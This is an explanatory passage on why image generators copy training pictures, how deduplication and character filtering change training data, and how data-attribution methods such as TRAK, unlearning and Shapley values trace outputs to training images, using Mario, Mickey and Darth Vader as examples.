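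When Somepalli and colleagues repeated pictures more often in training, copying generally increased if the caption stayed fixed but decreased if the captions varied. Consistent with this, Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied some of the most repeated pictures in LAION, but only those whose duplicates also had similar captions. Somepalli and colleagues compare a very specific caption to a key that retrieves one picture from the model's memory.

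The name "Mario" alone doesn't retrieve any particular picture, because of the averaging described earlier. But a film's full title followed by "official poster" may match only one picture, which hundreds of websites have posted with nearly the same words. Models should therefore reproduce official pictures more often from long, specific prompts than from a character's name alone, although nobody seems to have tested this on characters.

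Stable Diffusion 2.1 still copied training images, even though its developers had removed duplicates before training. Somepalli and colleagues ran it on 100,000 prompts written by users and compared the outputs with about 400 million training images. About 1.2% of the outputs scored above 0.5 on SSCD, the threshold they used for likely copies. Some of these were false alarms caused by simple textures, but the search covered only about 40% of the training data and would also have missed some copies.

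### Copying in newer models

Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, link copying in version 1.4 to the way it pads short prompts. The text encoder always outputs 77 positions, and version 1.4 fills the unused ones by repeating the marker for the end of the text. CLIP's training makes that marker a summary of the whole prompt, so a short prompt sends the image network more than 30 near-copies of the same summary. Blanking out or replacing these extra positions greatly reduced copying without retraining. Version 2.1 uses a different encoder that pads prompts in another way, so deduplication can't be the only reason it copies less than version 1.4.

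Deduplication also tends to miss pictures that repeat only in part, like the T-shirt listings described earlier. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* reports that duplicate searches of LAION often failed to flag different versions of one product photograph, because each carried a different printed design. Listings that use the same photograph with a different character on the T-shirt can therefore count as different pictures. The study found this kind of copying in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney v6.1, though less than in older models.

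Kim and No write that researchers have not yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorisation, and most studies use Stable Diffusion 1.4. Lian, Cai and colleagues, for instance, studied versions 1.4 and 2.0 in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026). They traced copying largely to a few attention heads, the parallel units that carry out cross-attention. In each of the first four cross-attention layers, weakening the three heads whose attention changed most with the prompt made the outputs less like the training pictures. Weakening the three that changed least had almost no effect.

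Image generators that don't work by removing noise also copy training pictures. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) tested models that build a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. When given the beginnings of training pictures, the largest version of one of them, VAR, completed 698 almost exactly.

All such counts depend on a chosen similarity threshold. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) instead compared suspected copies with control pictures that the model had not memorised. At an expected false-alarm rate of 5%, they confirmed that Stable Diffusion 1.4 copies 36 of the 61 pictures in a standard benchmark, or 46 with a statistic that also catches occasional copying.

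Majhi and Bagchi also trained small models on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and generated 500 pictures with each. After training on 100 distinct pictures, 483 of the outputs were copies. That fell to 103 after training on 500 pictures, 2 after 1,000, and none after 2,000 or more. A sample of 500 is too small to reveal rare copying, such as the rate of roughly one in a thousand that Nasr and colleagues found on the same dataset. Still, copying dropped quickly as the number of distinct training pictures grew.

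### Forty official pictures and 80,000 others

Suppose a studio has released 40 pictures of its hero, and the web holds 500 copies of each. Fans, shops and photographers have posted another 80,000 pictures of the hero, all different. Perfect deduplication would keep one copy of each picture.

| | Before deduplication | After deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Official files | 20,000 | 40 |
| Derivative pictures | 80,000 | 80,000 |
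| Total | 100,000 | 80,040 |
| Official share | 20% | 0.05% |

Before deduplication, the model trains on each official picture 500 times as often as on any fan picture. It would probably memorise some of the 40 official pictures, especially those that always carry the same caption, and learn the character in general from the rest. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025), a model trained on a partly repeated dataset memorised the repeated part and still produced new pictures based on the rest.

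After deduplication, copies of the 40 pictures should become rarer. The model can still learn the character, because the 80,000 remaining pictures far exceed the estimated imitation thresholds of a few hundred. Deduplication makes the model less likely to reproduce the studio's poster, but the hero's costume, face and colours remain as easy to learn as before.

Deduplication also makes the training more indirect. The 40 official pictures would probably not be enough to teach the model the character, so it would have to rely on the derivative ones. A developer who deduplicates to avoid copying the studio's pictures therefore ends up with a model that learned the character almost entirely from pictures made by other people.

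Real collections would shift less than this one, for two reasons. First, official material includes more than a few posters. If fans had also posted 5,000 clearly different frames from the hero's film, most would survive deduplication, and the official share would then be about 6%. Second, derivative pictures also repeat. Abbas and colleagues found that many near-duplicates are product photographs that several online shops display in slightly different styles, so deduplication might remove most of a popular toy's listings.

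Deduplication can also weaken the link between a character's name and appearance. SemDeDup compares pictures but not their captions. If 300 of the 500 copies of a poster name the hero and the others have captions like "IMG_2041", SemDeDup may keep a copy without the name. This matters less if developers later recaption every picture with a model that recognises the hero.

Deduplication could affect an obscure character more. If the same 40 official pictures, again with 500 copies each, accompanied only 100 fan pictures, deduplication would reduce 20,100 files to 140 pictures, which is below most estimates of the imitation threshold. The model might then fail to learn the character at all. Famous characters have many more pictures. Even the loosest SemDeDup setting, which removed 80% of LAION-440M, would leave about 20,000 of the roughly 100,000 captioned Mickey Mouse pictures estimated earlier,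 if it cut them at the average rate.

### Removing a character from the data

Keeping a model from learning a character means removing pictures based on what they show. Somepalli and colleagues point out that methods for deleting concepts from finished models need a list of everything to delete, which is impractical for billions of pictures covering countless subjects. A filter for training data needs the same list, which grows every year as studios create new characters.

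Excluding websites is simpler but misses many of the pictures. Blocking Nintendo's site would remove some official art but leave the copies on fan wikis and Pinterest, along with nearly all the fan art. Removing every picture with "Mario" in its caption would be as unreliable as counting pictures of him by caption.

A filter that looks at the pictures needs some way to recognise each character. The Cosmos developers built a search engine from the embeddings they used for deduplication, and it can search their whole training set using ordinary words. A developer could use such a tool to find the pictures most likely to show Mario, then have a slower, more accurate model check each one. Developers who already run a captioning model on every picture could also have it list any characters it recognises, with little extra compute.

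Suppose that 300,000 of 2.3 billion pictures show one character, and that a detector finds 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It would remove 285,000 pictures of the character and 2.3 million unrelated ones. The 15,000 it missed would still be many times the imitation threshold. To leave fewer than 300, it would have to find more than 99.9% of them. GPT-4V and the detector in Sony AI's 2026 study, both described earlier, made far more mistakes than that would allow.

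False alarms add up as the list of characters gets longer. With 1,000 characters and independent mistakes, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per character would flag about 63% of unrelated pictures, while a rate of 0.001% would flag about 1%. A second check of the flagged pictures would reduce the number wrongly removed, but at the 0.1% rate it would have to cover a large part of the collection.

Small and partial appearances are even harder to find. An embedding of a whole picture mostly describes its main subject, so a Mario poster on the far wall of a restaurant barely changes it. Finding the poster requires a detector that scans each region of the picture separately, which takes more computation. If the detector finds it, the developer has to decide whether to drop the whole photograph. Blurring the poster would keep the photograph but add blurred rectangles to the training data. Leaving the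 poster in may do little harm unless a captioning model adds Mario's name.

Filtering also removes pictures that people made and shared lawfully, such as cosplayers' photographs of themselves, stills in film reviews, parodies, news photographs of a Thanksgiving parade, and the Creative Commons snapshots on which CommonCanvas trained. The model would then get worse at drawing toy shops, carnivals and children's birthday parties. Developers would also have to choose which versions of a character to remove. Anyone in the United States may now use the Mickey of *Steamboat Willie*, but a detector that reliably spots the modern Mickey would probably flag the 1928 one too, unless developers trained it to tell the two apart by details such as the gloves.

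## Tracing an output back to its training images

*Data attribution* estimates how much particular training images contributed to a generated picture. Counting the official and derivative pictures of Mario in a dataset would not show which of them a generator learned to draw him from.

### Resemblance, influence and necessity

Suppose a generator draws Mario jumping over a puddle. Tracing the drawing to its training images could mean finding the images that look like it, the ones that influenced it, or the ones without which the model could not have produced it. These can be completely different images. The closest lookalike may be a fan drawing whose removal would have changed nothing, because the model learned the same thing from thousands of other pictures. Photographs of puddles probably had some influence, though they look nothing like Mario. There may be no single image that the model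 needed.

Only influence and necessity depend on what would have happened with other training data. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, define the counterfactual influence of a group of images S in a way that amounts to

I(S) = V(θ_{D∖S}) − V(θ_D)

D is the whole training set, and S is a subset of it. θ_D and θ_{D∖S} are the parameters of models trained on D and on D without S. V is the quantity the researcher measures, usually the model's error in predicting the noise added to the generated picture. If I(S) is large, the model trained without S does much worse on the picture, so S influenced the picture. S is necessary if the model trained without it cannot produce the picture, or the character, at all.

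The choice of V matters a lot for characters. The error on the puddle drawing could rise because the model has become worse at drawing water, even if it can still draw Mario. To measure that ability, V would have to be something like the share of pictures, over many prompts, in which viewers fail to recognise him. Most attribution methods use the error anyway, because it is easy to compute and changes smoothly with the parameters.

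Computing I(S) exactly for every image takes one training run per image. CommonCanvas used faster training methods to cut the cost of a run to roughly $40,000. At that price, leaving out each of Stable Diffusion's 2.3 billion images in turn would cost about $92 trillion. The results would also be mostly noise, because removing one image in 2.3 billion changes a model far less than changing the random seed does. Attribution methods are attempts to estimate I(S) without retraining, or to replace it with a measure that takes less compute.

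### Similarity search

The substitute that needs the least computation is a similarity search, which returns the training images whose embeddings are closest to the output's. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) measured about 10 milliseconds per output for a CLIP search over roughly 100,000 images.

The images a search returns depend on the network that made the embeddings, as in deduplication. Results from DINO, a Meta network that learned from pictures without captions, fall somewhere between those of SSCD and CLIP. Characters pose a further problem, because a generated Mario is usually clean, centred and well lit, and its nearest training images will tend to be clean and centred too. The search therefore favours Nintendo's own artwork and the best fan art over snapshots of toys, regardless of which the model learned from.

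### Gradient methods

Influence functions, which come from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate the effect of removing an image from the finished model:

I(i) ≈ (1/N) · g_Vᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here N is the number of training images. The gradient gᵢ is a list with one number per parameter. It gives the direction along which the error on image i changes fastest, and so the direction along which training on that image moves the model. H measures how sharply the error over the whole training set rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying gᵢ by the inverse of H estimates how far the parameters would move if image i were removed. The gradient g_V measures how V changes when the parameters move.

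For the original Stable Diffusion, with about 890 million parameters, H would have nearly 800 quadrillion entries. TRAK, a method from 2023, therefore multiplies every gradient by a random matrix P that shortens it drastically:

I(i) ≈ (Pᵀg_V)ᵀ (PᵀHP)⁻¹ (Pᵀgᵢ)

Randomly shortening gradients roughly preserves the angles between them, so images that change the model in similar ways still have similar gradients. It also adds distortion, and the shortened gradients are still large. In Wang and colleagues' test, they took up 290 GB for a 19 GB training set.

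Attribution methods need a further change for diffusion models because the training error, and therefore the gradient for an image, varies with the random noise drawn. D-TRAK replaces the error with the squared length of the network's prediction. DAS, the Diffusion Attribution Score, estimates how much the prediction itself would differ between models trained with and without the image.

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) presents TID, a method similar to DAS that adds the same noise to the output and to every training image before comparing them. Giving each image its own noise instead lowered TID's score from 0.835 to 0.758, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than removing images at random and 1 is perfect. Leaving out two mathematically required correction terms made almost no difference.

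### Unlearning the output

Wang and some of the same colleagues had introduced a different approach in 2024, which they call attribution by unlearning. They make the model worse at the generated picture and check which training images it then handles worse as well. The model takes one step

θ′ = θ + (α/N) · F⁻¹ ∇L(x̂, θ)

where x̂ is the generated picture with its prompt, L is the training error and α is the size of the step. Moving along the gradient ∇L raises the error on x̂. F, the Fisher information matrix, limits changes to parameters that matter for everything else. Each training image then gets the score

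score(i) = L(xᵢ, θ′) − L(xᵢ, θ)

If unlearning a drawing of Mario spoils the model's handling of a particular box cover, the box cover gets a high score.

This method is closely related to influence functions. For a small step, the change in error on image i is about (α/N) · gᵢᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(x̂), which is the formula for influence functions with F in place of H. In practice, the researcher measures the change directly and has no gradients to compress or store. But this is slow, because the computer has to run the altered model on every training image for every output. Wang and colleagues needed 2.28 hours per output with about 100,000 training images.

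In 2025 Wang and colleagues distilled this slow method into a fast search. They generated 5,000 pictures, used DINO to find the 10,000 training images closest to each, and ranked those with an improved version of the unlearning method, producing 50 million ranked pairs. They then trained a small network on top of DINO and CLIP's text encoder so that the similarity between two embeddings predicts the rank. A search with the new embeddings takes 18.7 milliseconds, compared with 46.7 seconds for D-TRAK and 2.28 hours for the unlearning method, so they describe it as 2,500 to 400,000 times faster.

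The search is fast, but it only ranks the training images and does not estimate how much each one contributed. It therefore cannot distinguish an output that depends mainly on one image from an output to which ten thousand images each contributed a little. It also reproduces the errors of the method it imitates. When the team repeated the experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the search worked well only if the embeddings included the captions, apparently because the unlearning scores themselves track text similarity. For a prompt such as "Mario", this probably moves images captioned "Mario" up the list, while a good likeness of him whose caption describes a street may hardly appear.

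Liu and colleagues distilled their own gradient method in a similar way. Their search, TIDE, uses the generator's internal activations and can return the training images in milliseconds, before the generator finishes the picture.

### Retraining as the test

The standard test is to train a new model from scratch without the highest-ranked images and measure how much worse it reproduces the original output. Wang and colleagues did this for 110 generated pictures, using a small model trained on MS-COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs. The table shows the rise in the new model's error on the original output, in thousandths, and the CLIP similarity between the original picture and the new model's picture from the same starting noise.

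| How the removed images were chosen | Time per output | Rise in error, 500 removed | Rise in error, 4,000 removed | Similarity to original, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | none | 3.51 | 3.47 | 0.785 |
| CLIP image similarity | 10.3 ms | 4.18 | 6.44 | 0.679 |
| DINO similarity | 11.6 ms | 4.76 | 8.06 | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 3.76 min | 5.18 | 7.05 | 0.749 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 5.44 | 9.59 | 0.644 |
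| Unlearning, improved version | 2.28 h | 5.83 | 10.70 | 0.580 |
| Distilled search | 18.7 ms | 5.28 | 9.35 | 0.605 |

Removing images at random raises the error by about 3.5, whether 500 or 4,000 are removed, so that much of the increase comes from using a different model. Any increase beyond that is due to the ranking. The distilled search keeps most of the slow method's advantage over random removal and modestly outperforms plain DINO. Removing 500 images, about half a per cent of the data, has a small effect whichever method selects them.

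Liu and colleagues removed the top 2% of images for each output and scored the methods on the scale from 0.5 to 1 described above. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, DINO similarity scored 0.631 and the best method, another form of unlearning, scored 0.870. The gap was smaller on MS-COCO, where DINO scored 0.731 and TID scored 0.783. MS-COCO is the closest of their three datasets to Stable Diffusion's training data because it is the only one with free-text captions, and there DINO's plain search for lookalikes did nearly as well as the elaborate methods.

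Neither team retrained Stable Diffusion. For that model, Wang and colleagues could check only that the fast search agrees with the slow method, which leaves open whether the slow method is right.

### Attribution without the model

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, use no model at all. They start from the weighted average of training pictures that an ideal generator would compute, since its weights already look like attribution scores. Because that average can only return whole training pictures, they compare small patches instead. For a noisy patch x from the output, a training patch u gets the weight

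w(u) = exp(−‖x − √ᾱ·u‖² / 2(1−ᾱ)) / Σᵥ exp(−‖x − √ᾱ·v‖² / 2(1−ᾱ))

where ᾱ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases and the sum runs over all training patches v. Adding up the weights of an image's best patches gives its score.

The patch method was tested with the *linear datamodelling score*. A researcher trains models on random halves of the data, in this case 64 of them, and adds up the attribution scores of the images in each half to predict how well that half's model will handle a picture. The score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the models' actual performance, so 100% is perfect. For generated celebrity faces, the patch method scored 13.9%, D-TRAK 16.8% and CLIP similarity 3.0%. The patch method does well for one that doesn't use the model, but even D-TRAK's rank correlation of 0.17 is weak, even on a small dataset of faces only.

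Zhao and colleagues removed the 1,000 images their method ranked highest, retrained the model, and regenerated the faces. The new faces had a median pixel distance of 14.4 from the originals, compared with 13.2 for D-TRAK's selection and 10.3 for CLIP's. The method gives the same result for every model trained on the same data, which Zhao and colleagues accept, calling it a principled guess. For characters, comparing pixels probably favours pictures in the same medium. A flat drawing of Mario shares few patches with a photograph of a plush Mario, even if thousands of such photographs helped the model learn him.

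*FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) also works without the model. It multiplies each image's similarity to the output by a measure of how distinctive the image is, then raises the score of images that fit the output in a knowledge graph, a network of facts about artists and movements. By design, images that resemble many others get less weight. Pictures of a famous character resemble many others almost by definition, so this score would favour an odd Mario over a standard one. The designers based this weighting on their view of which images deserve credit and did not derive it from any model's behaviour.

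### What came back for Mario and Pikachu

Most of these methods score the whole picture, so a pencil drawing of Pikachu tends to bring back pencil drawings, which doesn't help trace where the model learned Pikachu. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) changes the quantity V so that it follows one concept. It subtracts the network's prediction for the prompt "character" from its prediction for "character, Mario", the same kind of subtraction that negative prompts use. The difference is the direction in which the name shifts the picture, and an image scores highly if training on it pushed the model the same way.

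The Concept-TRAK experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a sample of 100,000 LAION images, with subjects including Mario, Mickey Mouse and the Simpsons. For the Simpsons, some of the returned images showed other cartoon characters. Another test used pictures of Pikachu and the Simpsons in the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso, and a vision-language model checked whether each of the ten highest-ranked images showed the character. For single outputs, 58% of Concept-TRAK's images did, while none from TRAK, D-TRAK or DAS did. Averaging over 256 generated pictures raised Concept-TRAK to 72.5% and TRAK to 45%.

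The pool of 100,000 images was very small for this purpose. Willison and Baio's sample suggests that only about four in every 100,000 LAION captions mention Mickey Mouse. If the pool was a random sample, most of the ten images returned as the most influential Mickeys would have had to show something else. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score may be impossible for this reason. Their method took 32 GPU-hours to process 100,000 images. At that rate, the 600 million images used in the last stages of Stable Diffusion's training would take 192,000 GPU-hours, more than the 150,000 that Ren and colleagues give for training version 1.4, though on slower chips.

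Park and colleagues also checked only whether the character appears in the returned pictures, not whether each picture was official art, fan art or a toy. No published attribution run on a character prompt appears to have sorted pictures this way. Alkhatib and colleagues print dataset photographs beside CommonCanvas's images of Spider-Man and Darth Vader but give no attribution scores, so the photographs show that such pictures were in the data, not that they shaped the output.

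The closest thing to a result that sorts influential training images by type is for painting styles. Ren and colleagues trained an image generator on almost no art, trained it further on a few paintings by one artist, and ran an existing similarity-based attribution method on its outputs. For a picture in the style of Picasso, the five training images ranked most influential were all from the added paintings. For Matisse and Roy Lichtenstein, the top-ranked images were ordinary photographs. The test covered only three pictures, and nobody retrained the model without the photographs, but it is a reason not to assume that the most influential images are the ones that look most like the source.

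Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, describe a newer method that traces one aspect of a picture separately from the rest. It compares the network's internal activations with and without that aspect at several stages of noise removal. They trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it draw red triangles. About 93% of the ten highest-ranked training images had the shape or colour being traced. For shape, the figure for TRAK was 34%. It would be useful to separate Mario's look from the pose and drawing style in the same way, but their tests cover shapes, object classes and art styles, and no characters.

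### When every image is replaceable

Better rankings would not solve the main difficulty with characters, which is that their pictures are redundant. The invented collection from the discussion of deduplication has 20,000 official files (40 pictures, 500 copies each) and 80,000 derivative pictures of one hero. Assume that a model can draw the hero if it has trained on at least 300 images of it, about the middle of the published estimates. Removing any one of the 100,000 images would not change that. Each image's counterfactual influence is therefore zero, and so is the sum of all 100,000 influences, although the model could not draw the hero without the collection.

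Researchers have known about this for some time. A survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), notes that a group of related examples can have a total effect much larger than the sum of the individual effects. Heo and colleagues explain why, and add a correction:

I(S) ≈ (1/N) · g_Vᵀ u_S + (1/2N²) · u_Sᵀ H_V u_S

Here u_S is the estimated shift in the parameters for the whole group, and H_V describes the curvature of V. The first term is the sum of the individual influences. The second grows with the square of the group's size when the images all push the parameters the same way, as pictures of one character would. In tests on small classifiers, this estimate tracked actual retraining much better than the sum alone. But it is still an estimate extrapolated from the trained model's parameters, and in our example the character disappears only after 99,700 images are removed.

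The same difficulty makes the retraining test unreliable. Park and colleagues point out that if the data contain many examples of a concept, removing even the top half of the images leaves enough for the model to reproduce it, so the measured drop is small and the test understates the removed images' influence. After enough removals, the model can abruptly lose the ability. A good attribution method for Mario could therefore score badly on this standard test.

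### Dividing the credit

Game theory has a way to share out a result among contributors who can replace one another. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a contributor's average effect over all the groups it could join:

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

There are n contributors, S runs over every group that leaves out i, v(S) is the value of a model trained on that group's data, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of groups of the same size. With only two contributors, official (O) and derivative (D), it reduces to

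φ_O = ½ · [v(O) − v(nobody)] + ½ · [v(O and D) − v(D)]

Let v be 1 if the model can draw the hero and 0 if it can't. Before deduplication, each group alone passes the threshold of 300 pictures, so the official group's share is φ_O = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ½, and the derivative group gets the other half. Deduplication leaves 40 official pictures, which is below the threshold, so φ_O falls to ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.

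| | Before deduplication | After deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Official images | 20,000 | 40 |
| Derivative images | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Can the official group alone teach the hero? | Yes | No |
| Can the derivative group alone? | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of removing the official group | None | None |
| Effect of removing the derivative group | None | The model loses the hero |
| Shapley value, official | ½ | 0 |
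| Shapley value, derivative | ½ | 1 |

The left-hand column counts each repeat as a distinct picture, which favors the studio. If repeats taught the model nothing new, the official group would count as 40 pictures before deduplication as well, and the derivative group would get all the credit in both columns. The true value of a repeat is presumably in between, and the official group reaches 300 if each extra copy counts for as little as 1.3% of a new picture, since 40 × (1 + 499 × 0.013) is about 300. However, a model that had seen only those 40 pictures might repeat the posters and fail to draw the hero in a new pose, so the credit also depends on whether copying a poster counts as drawing him.

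The split also depends on what counts as a contributor. If the derivative pictures are divided into fan art, costumes and toys, each with more than 300 images, then before deduplication there are four contributors, any one of which would have been enough for the model to learn the hero. The official share drops from a half to a quarter, even though the data and the model are the same. If every image counts as its own contributor, the official share becomes 20%, which is its share of the files.

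An even split also doesn't always mean that the groups were interchangeable. If a minor character had 200 official and 200 derivative pictures, the model would need both groups to learn the character, and the Shapley value would again give each a half. Removing either group would then prevent the model from learning the character, whereas removing either group from the collection above has no effect. Anyone who reports a Shapley value for a character should also report the effect of removing each group.

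The calculation takes much more compute as contributors are added, because each one doubles the number of possible groups and every group needs its own model. In *SurrogateSHAP*, Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) avoid training all these models. They estimate what a model trained only on certain artists would produce by prompting the full model with only those artists' names. They do this for several hundred groups, fit a set of decision trees to the results, and calculate the Shapley values from the trees. For a small test model, this took 11 minutes per group instead of 234.

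The method was tested on 258 Post-Impressionist painters, using the average aesthetic score of the generated pictures as the value to attribute. Its linear datamodelling score was 39%. Leaving out one painter at a time scored about zero, probably because one painter in 258 has little effect on the average. Removing the 20% of painters the method ranked highest and retraining lowered the aesthetic score by 7.7%, a larger drop than with any other method tested.

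The shortcut does not work for characters, though. It identifies contributors by the words in their captions and assumes that a model trained on fewer contributors would respond to a caption roughly as the full model does. Nintendo and its fans both write "Mario" in their captions, so the shortcut would use the same generated images of Mario to represent a model trained only on Nintendo's pictures and one trained only on fans' pictures. It would treat either set of pictures as sufficient and give each half the credit, even if the model had learned nothing from Nintendo's.

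### Who can run these methods

| Method | Model weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Not needed, but the training recipe is | All of it, with captions |
| Similarity search | Not needed | Images or their stored embeddings |
| Patch comparison (Zhao and colleagues) | Not needed | Images |
| FrED | Not needed | Images and a knowledge graph |
| Influence functions, TRAK, D-TRAK, DAS, Concept-TRAK | Needed | Images and captions |
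| Unlearning | Needed | Images and captions, again for every output |
| Distilled search (Wang and colleagues) | Needed to build the search | Images and captions once, then stored embeddings |
| SurrogateSHAP | Access to generate pictures is enough | Captions sorted by contributor |

Outsiders can run all of these methods on CommonCanvas, whose weights, photographs and captions are public. For Stable Diffusion, they have the weights but only the training images that are still online. For commercial generators, they can only produce outputs, so even a similarity search is impossible unless the company runs it or shares the training data.

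The attribution methods score only the images used to train the image network, so none of them can attribute any part of an output to the unpublished images used to train CLIP, which supplies the text encoder.

The missing experiment would be cheapest to start with CommonCanvas. A researcher could gather every photograph showing Darth Vader in its training data, rank them with Concept-TRAK, and have people label the top few hundred as costumes, toys, statues, posters or stray film stills. Retraining the model with one kind removed at a time would show whether it can learn the character without that kind. Testing all five would cost about $200,000, plus the cost of a few repeat runs.

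## What a recognisable character proves about the training data

Outsiders can't run attribution methods on most commercial generators, so they usually infer what was in the training data from the images the generators produce. In January 2024, technology journalist Avram Piltch tested six image services. All except ChatGPT drew Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Bugs Bunny when asked for them by name. All six drew at least one famous character in response to generic requests such as "video game plumber". His Tom's Hardware article, *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*, concludes that the services could not draw Mario without having been trained on many images of him.

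Many people take this reasoning further. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. The model draws the character.
2. It could do so only if its developer had trained it on pictures of the character.
3. Those pictures came from the canonical source.
4. Therefore the developer trained on the film or game.

Checking whether a model draws the character is fairly easy, although the automatic detectors described earlier got between a sixth and a third of their test pictures wrong. Any conclusion about the training data has to be inferred from what the model draws.

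### Characters that come from the user or the service

Sometimes the user's prompt supplies the character's appearance. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) objects that people who infer copying from an output overlook the user's part in it, including how specific the prompt was and how much information it contained. If a prompt lists a red cap, a bushy moustache and blue overalls, a picture of Mario proves little more than that the model can draw those things. The name "Pikachu" doesn't describe what the character looks like, so if the prompt gives only the name, the details of a correct picture must come from somewhere other than the prompt.

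A recognisable character can also come from a user's upload. According to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), users of its video generator Seedance 2.5 can add up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips to a single request. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* shows how little a model needs to have learned about the character in that case. The researchers had Stable Diffusion XL redraw pictures of copyrighted characters while keeping the character in each, then had a second model animate the results. Their detector, which compares a video's frames with a library of reference pictures, flagged 138 of 139 such videos and none of 112 clean ones.

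The detector can't show how a character got into a video, though. The clean videos showed invented characters, so the test included no famous character that a model had drawn from its training alone. Someone who finds Spider-Man in a video posted online can't tell from the video whether the generator learned to draw him in training or the user uploaded an image of him.

A service may also search the web before drawing and pass a picture or description of a new character to a model that was never trained on either. Or a third party may have trained the model further. Pierre-Carl Langlais changed how Stable Diffusion XL drew Mickey by training it on 96 stills from 1928 Disney cartoons, and Verma and colleagues taught Stable Diffusion 1.4 the face of Javier Milei with a few hundred photographs. In such cases, someone other than the developer whose data are in dispute trained the model on pictures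 of the subject.

With an open model, a tester can rule most of this out by running the original files on their own computer with a short prompt, no uploads and no search. With a commercial service, the tester has to trust the company's account of what happens between the prompt and the picture. Even in the open-model test, a text encoder that somebody else trained may supply part of a character's look. Bogen and colleagues warn that a model retrained without any in-copyright image of Spider-Man might still draw him.

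Still, if a model with no outside help repeatedly draws a detailed, correct Pikachu from the name alone, by far the most likely explanation is that somebody's training data included pictures of Pikachu. Piltch's inference about Mario is sound to that extent.

### Four different claims about the data

A recognisable character in a model's output is much weaker evidence that the model trained on the canonical source than that it trained on pictures of the character. CommonCanvas drew Darth Vader after training on Flickr photographs, and most large web collections probably contain enough derivative pictures of any famous character for a model to learn it.

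When Piltch asked Meta's generator for a "video game plumber", he repeatedly got photorealistic pictures of ordinary people in Mario or Luigi outfits, often of a different gender or race from Mario. These results fit a model that learned the costume from cosplay and Halloween photographs. But a model that learned Mario from Nintendo's art might also put his clothes on a photorealistic plumber, and a service that rewrites prompts to vary the people in its pictures could explain the differences in gender and race.

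When people say that a company "trained on" a character, they can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What else could explain the output | What would help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained on pictures of the character | A detailed prompt, an upload, a web search or later fine-tuning | The character appears from a short prompt to the original model |
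| The developer trained on stills from the film | Fan art, costumes, toys and posters | Near-exact copies of frames |
| The developer trained on the whole film | Trailers, press stills and clips that fans posted | Copies of many obscure frames, or of long continuous passages |
| The developer trained on an unlicensed copy | A licence that outsiders haven't seen | Contracts, download records or the rights holder's word |

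No output can establish that a copy in the training data was unlicensed, because a frame looks the same whether the developer paid for it, found it on a fan wiki or took it from a pirated disc. Unlicensed material can also include more than the studio's work, since a fan's drawing has its own copyright and most web collections include such drawings without the artist's permission.

### How much an output should change someone's mind

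An output supports a claim only if it would be less likely to appear were the claim false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes this exact:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

H is the claim and E is the evidence. The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that H is "the developer trained on the film itself", and that a developer who didn't would have trained on pictures other people had posted online. Suppose both possibilities seem equally likely at the start. The probabilities in the table are invented.

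| Evidence | Probability if the developer trained on the film | Probability if it didn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief in H, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recognisable character | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| A near-exact copy of a frame that exists only in the film | 0.20 | 0.001 | 200 | 99.5% |
| A near-exact copy of a frame that also circulates as a press still | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 67% |

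A recognisable character is almost no evidence that a model trained on the film, because a model trained on web data would draw the character anyway. A copied frame is far stronger evidence, although even a model that did train on the film is much less likely to produce one. If the studio also sent that frame to newspapers, it loses most of its value as evidence.

The starting odds matter too. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that a company trained on a particular film should raise that estimate to about 67%, not 99.5%, after seeing a copy of a frame that exists only in the film.

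If a model draws fifty characters from fifty films, the fiftieth adds almost nothing to the first as evidence that the developer trained on the studios' films. A web crawl that contains fan art of Batman will also contain fan art of Elsa, so one explanation covers all fifty. Treating the characters as independent evidence would mean multiplying fifty likelihood ratios of about 1.06, which gives about 15 and wrongly raises belief from 50% to 94%.

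### Film frames from Midjourney

The best-known near-copies of film frames appear in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and film artist Reid Southen published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2024. Southen entered short prompts related to particular films into an early version of Midjourney v6 and got pictures nearly identical to well-known shots. The pair then found that the single word "screencap", which names no film, actor or character, also produced pictures that closely resemble film frames.

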